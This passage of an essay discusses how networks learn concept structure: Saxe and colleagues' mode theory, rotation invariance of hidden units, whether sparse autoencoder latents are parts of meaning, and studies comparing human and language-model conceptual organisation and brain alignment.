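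If the network starts with very small weights, the time it takes to learn a mode is about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed of learning and $\epsilon$ is the mode's small starting strength. The strongest mode here takes a third to a quarter as long as the weakest. In between, the network makes systematic mistakes. With only the first mode, it predicts that a penguin flies with a score of 0.44, and later modes bring this down to 0. Saxe and colleagues found the same kind of error in their own example, where the network temporarily predicts that a salmon can fly. They compare it to children's belief that worms have bones.

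The network predicts distinctive properties least accurately at this stage. With one mode, the scores for a red breast are 0.54 for the robin, 0.44 for the sparrow and 0.24 for the penguin. The network cannot learn that only the robin has a red breast without the weaker modes.

Modes can also reveal groups that pairwise scores would miss. Suppose that among $N_o$ things and $N_f$ properties, a category contains $K_o$ things and $K_f$ properties. Each of these things has each of these properties with probability $p$, and all other combinations occur with probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

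$$C = \frac{(p - q)^2}{q(1 - q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

The network learns nothing about the category if $C$ is at most 1, and learns it better as $C$ rises above 1. With 1,000 things, 1,600 properties, $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, a category of 40 things and 40 properties has a coherence $C$ of 1.26, so the network can partly learn it. But the expected phi between two of its properties is only about 0.03, which is no larger than an ordinary chance fluctuation with 1,000 things. A graph that keeps only strong links would probably miss this group.

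Real norms do contain a few strong modes. *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* (Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers, 2023) used norms with 129 animals and 764 properties, and separate norms for tools. Ten modes captured most of the structure in each. Using these modes to correct a language model's answers about a new concept's properties made the answers agree better with people's, even when the modes were built from only 30% of the human data. This kind of correction probably helps less with unusual properties, because the strong modes capture them less precisely.

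Saxe and colleagues' theory covers a linear network that always gives the same output for the same item. They list context-dependent computation among the phenomena the theory can't explain, and a language model's response to "robin" depends on the rest of the text. The theory is evidence that networks can learn patterns of covariation instead of separate properties, but we can't use it to determine which patterns a transformer has learned.

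### Rotating the units

The modes don't correspond to particular hidden units. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, we can rotate the hidden layer's coordinates by any amount and undo the rotation in the output weights without changing the network's answers. This raises a serious objection to all statistics about individual units.

Take a network with two hidden units that has learned only the first two modes. At first, one unit represents the bird mode and the other the handle mode. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, counting a unit as active whenever its value isn't zero:

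| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts on which each unit is active | 3 and 2 of 6 | 5 and 5 of 6 |
| Phi between the units | −0.71 | 1 |
| Robin's score for wings | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| The same score without the first unit | 0 | 0.61 |

The rotation changes density, phi and the ablation effect but leaves every output the same. Units that looked like alternatives before the rotation look inseparable after it. If we care only about the function, neither description is more correct.

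The objection is weaker for a language model because thresholds make some directions matter more than others. The best reply so far is the rotation test by Ma and colleagues, which showed that the model's later layers respond differently to the latents' directions than to random mixtures of them. But the difference was sometimes tiny, and a random rotation is a weak baseline. An SAE trained from another random start might do just as well with different latents.

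Rotation leaves some quantities unchanged. Saxe and colleagues proved that if two networks solve the same task with the smallest possible weights, their hidden layers represent the same similarities between items, even though the individual units differ. Networks that start from small random weights come close to this, but networks that start from large ones can end up with different similarities. Comparing the subspaces that two groups of latents span has the same advantage over comparing lists of latents, because a subspace doesn't depend on the coordinates used within it.

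Saxe and colleagues also derived that, in these optimal networks, each mode has weight $s$ in the hidden layer's similarity matrix and $s^2$ in the outputs' similarity matrix. The bird mode is therefore 2.8 times as strong as the third mode in the hidden layer and 7.9 times as strong in the outputs. If anything similar holds for people or language models, similarity measured from answers will exaggerate broad categories compared with similarity measured from activations.

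### Are latents parts of meaning?

An older philosophical dispute raises a similar question about what the units are. Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, while defenders of decompositional views think its meaning has parts, so that "king" might consist of "male", "royal" and "leader". Language models seem to fit holism because they place words with similar meanings near one another, but SAEs seem to fit decomposition because they rebuild each activation from interpretable latents.

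Grindrod argues that this rebuilding proves little, because being able to reconstruct something from pieces doesn't show that the pieces mean anything. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will look alike, and we can recombine them to make many different words, but they aren't parts of the words' meanings.

The latents don't look much like basic meanings. Grindrod randomly sampled 25 from Gemma 2 2B, and their descriptions included salt, air conditioning systems, legal citations and video compression standards. Wider dictionaries make latents even more specific, and once there are more latents than words, training does little to favor the few elements from which all word meanings are built. Grindrod concludes that latents are better seen as further items in the network of similarities, alongside words.

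The paper strips are a good objection to relying on reconstruction alone. But latents have passed tests that the strips would fail, including steering and the comparison with random mixtures. These results suggest that some latents are useful units of computation, which is compatible with Grindrod's view that they aren't parts of word meanings. The 25 descriptions are only moderate evidence, because automatic labels can be wrong.

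One difficulty for Grindrod's position is that a network of similarities requires separate items, while directions form a continuous space, with infinitely many between any two latents. Grindrod answers that not every direction has a meaning, since we wouldn't expect a sensible feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for this pair but less so for days of the week or calendar years, where a whole curve of directions can be meaningful.

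Norm statistics are already holistic in a limited sense, because how distinctive "has a red breast" is depends on the other concepts in the table. But a property keeps its name when the table grows, whereas an SAE trained with more latents may have none that corresponds to a given latent in the smaller SAE.

### Comparing people with language models

People and models could organise concepts in similar ways even if the units differ. In an early test, Hansen and Hebart (2022, *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*) had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, list properties for 1,854 objects. They repeated this 30 times, each time with three different examples from the McRae norms. After filtering out rare answers, they had about 67 properties per concept, compared with 36 in the CSLB norms and 13 in the McRae norms.

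For the 317 objects that all three sets contain, similarity based on shared properties correlated with people's similarity judgements at 0.62 for GPT-3, 0.63 for the CSLB norms and 0.56 for the McRae norms. GPT-3 had human lists to imitate, so its lists may partly reflect how people answer this kind of question.

The filtering also suggests that distinctiveness matters little for similarity. It raised the average number of concepts per property from 3.0 to 10.7, making the properties much less distinctive, but the lists performed equally well in the tests.

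Agreement on one task doesn't show that a model has a single stable organisation of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares three tasks on the same 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. One used lists of properties, another asked which of two things was more similar to a third, and the last asked for similarity ratings of pairs. The researchers built a space of concepts from each task and measured how much of the variation in distances each space shared with the others.

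Among people, property lists shared 96% of the variation with the three-way choices and 84% with the ratings, even though the lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other data from Americans. The choices and ratings shared 72%. GPT-3's lists and choices also shared 72%, but its ratings shared less than half of the variation with either.

Most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from one task. The human ratings were averages over ten people, while GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair once, so random variation could explain part of the gap. The concepts also came from only two very different categories, reptiles and tools, so much of the human agreement may reflect that everyone separates the two. Asking the models to reason step by step made some of them more consistent, but still much less consistent than people.

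There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the result as a fundamental difference between people and language models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) tested 77 models with about 35,000 judgements each, but used only the three-way choices, so it can't show whether a model's answers agree across tasks.

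By contrast, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave language models definitions and had them infer the concepts. The models' internal representations converged on a shared structure that didn't depend on context, and these representations predicted human judgements of similarity and category membership. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, because the 2025 study measured activations in one kind of task and the 2023 study measured answers in three. A model could have stable representations and still use them differently when rating pairs.

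People and models may also disagree about similarity because they interpret the question differently. In a few examples from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people matched "cat" with "meow", while models matched it with "rat". The paper tentatively suggests that people sometimes judge by association where models judge by type.

Brain recordings avoid the need to ask questions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used the SAE latents of two language models to predict the brain activity of eight people who had each listened to about six hours of stories. GPT-4 sorted the latents into types, such as semantic and syntactic, and people checked a sample. In the best layer of GPT-2 XL, the predictions had these correlations with the recorded activity:

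| What the predictions used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All latents | 0.304 |
| Semantic latents (41% of the total) | 0.285 |
| Random latents, same number | 0.198 |
| Random latents, same total variance | 0.213 |
| Ratings of individual words | 0.194 |

The semantic latents did almost as well as the full set. But when Guo and colleagues averaged out the semantic latents and refitted, the predictions still had a correlation of 0.194, so the other latents carry much of the same information.

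The word ratings covered only concreteness, social content and two aspects of emotion, while there were about 6,700 semantic latents. The comparison therefore doesn't show that latents predict brain activity better than full feature norms would. Latents do have the advantage of changing with context, unlike fixed word ratings.

Guo and colleagues also divided the semantic latents into five topics, such as emotion and space, and used earlier brain studies to predict which of five brain regions would respond to each. Of the 25 pairs of topic and region, seven were statistically significant, and six of these were among the ten predicted. This is fairly good evidence that the topics match real differences between brain regions. But people and GPT-4 defined the topics, so the match doesn't show that the latents within each topic function as a group in the model.
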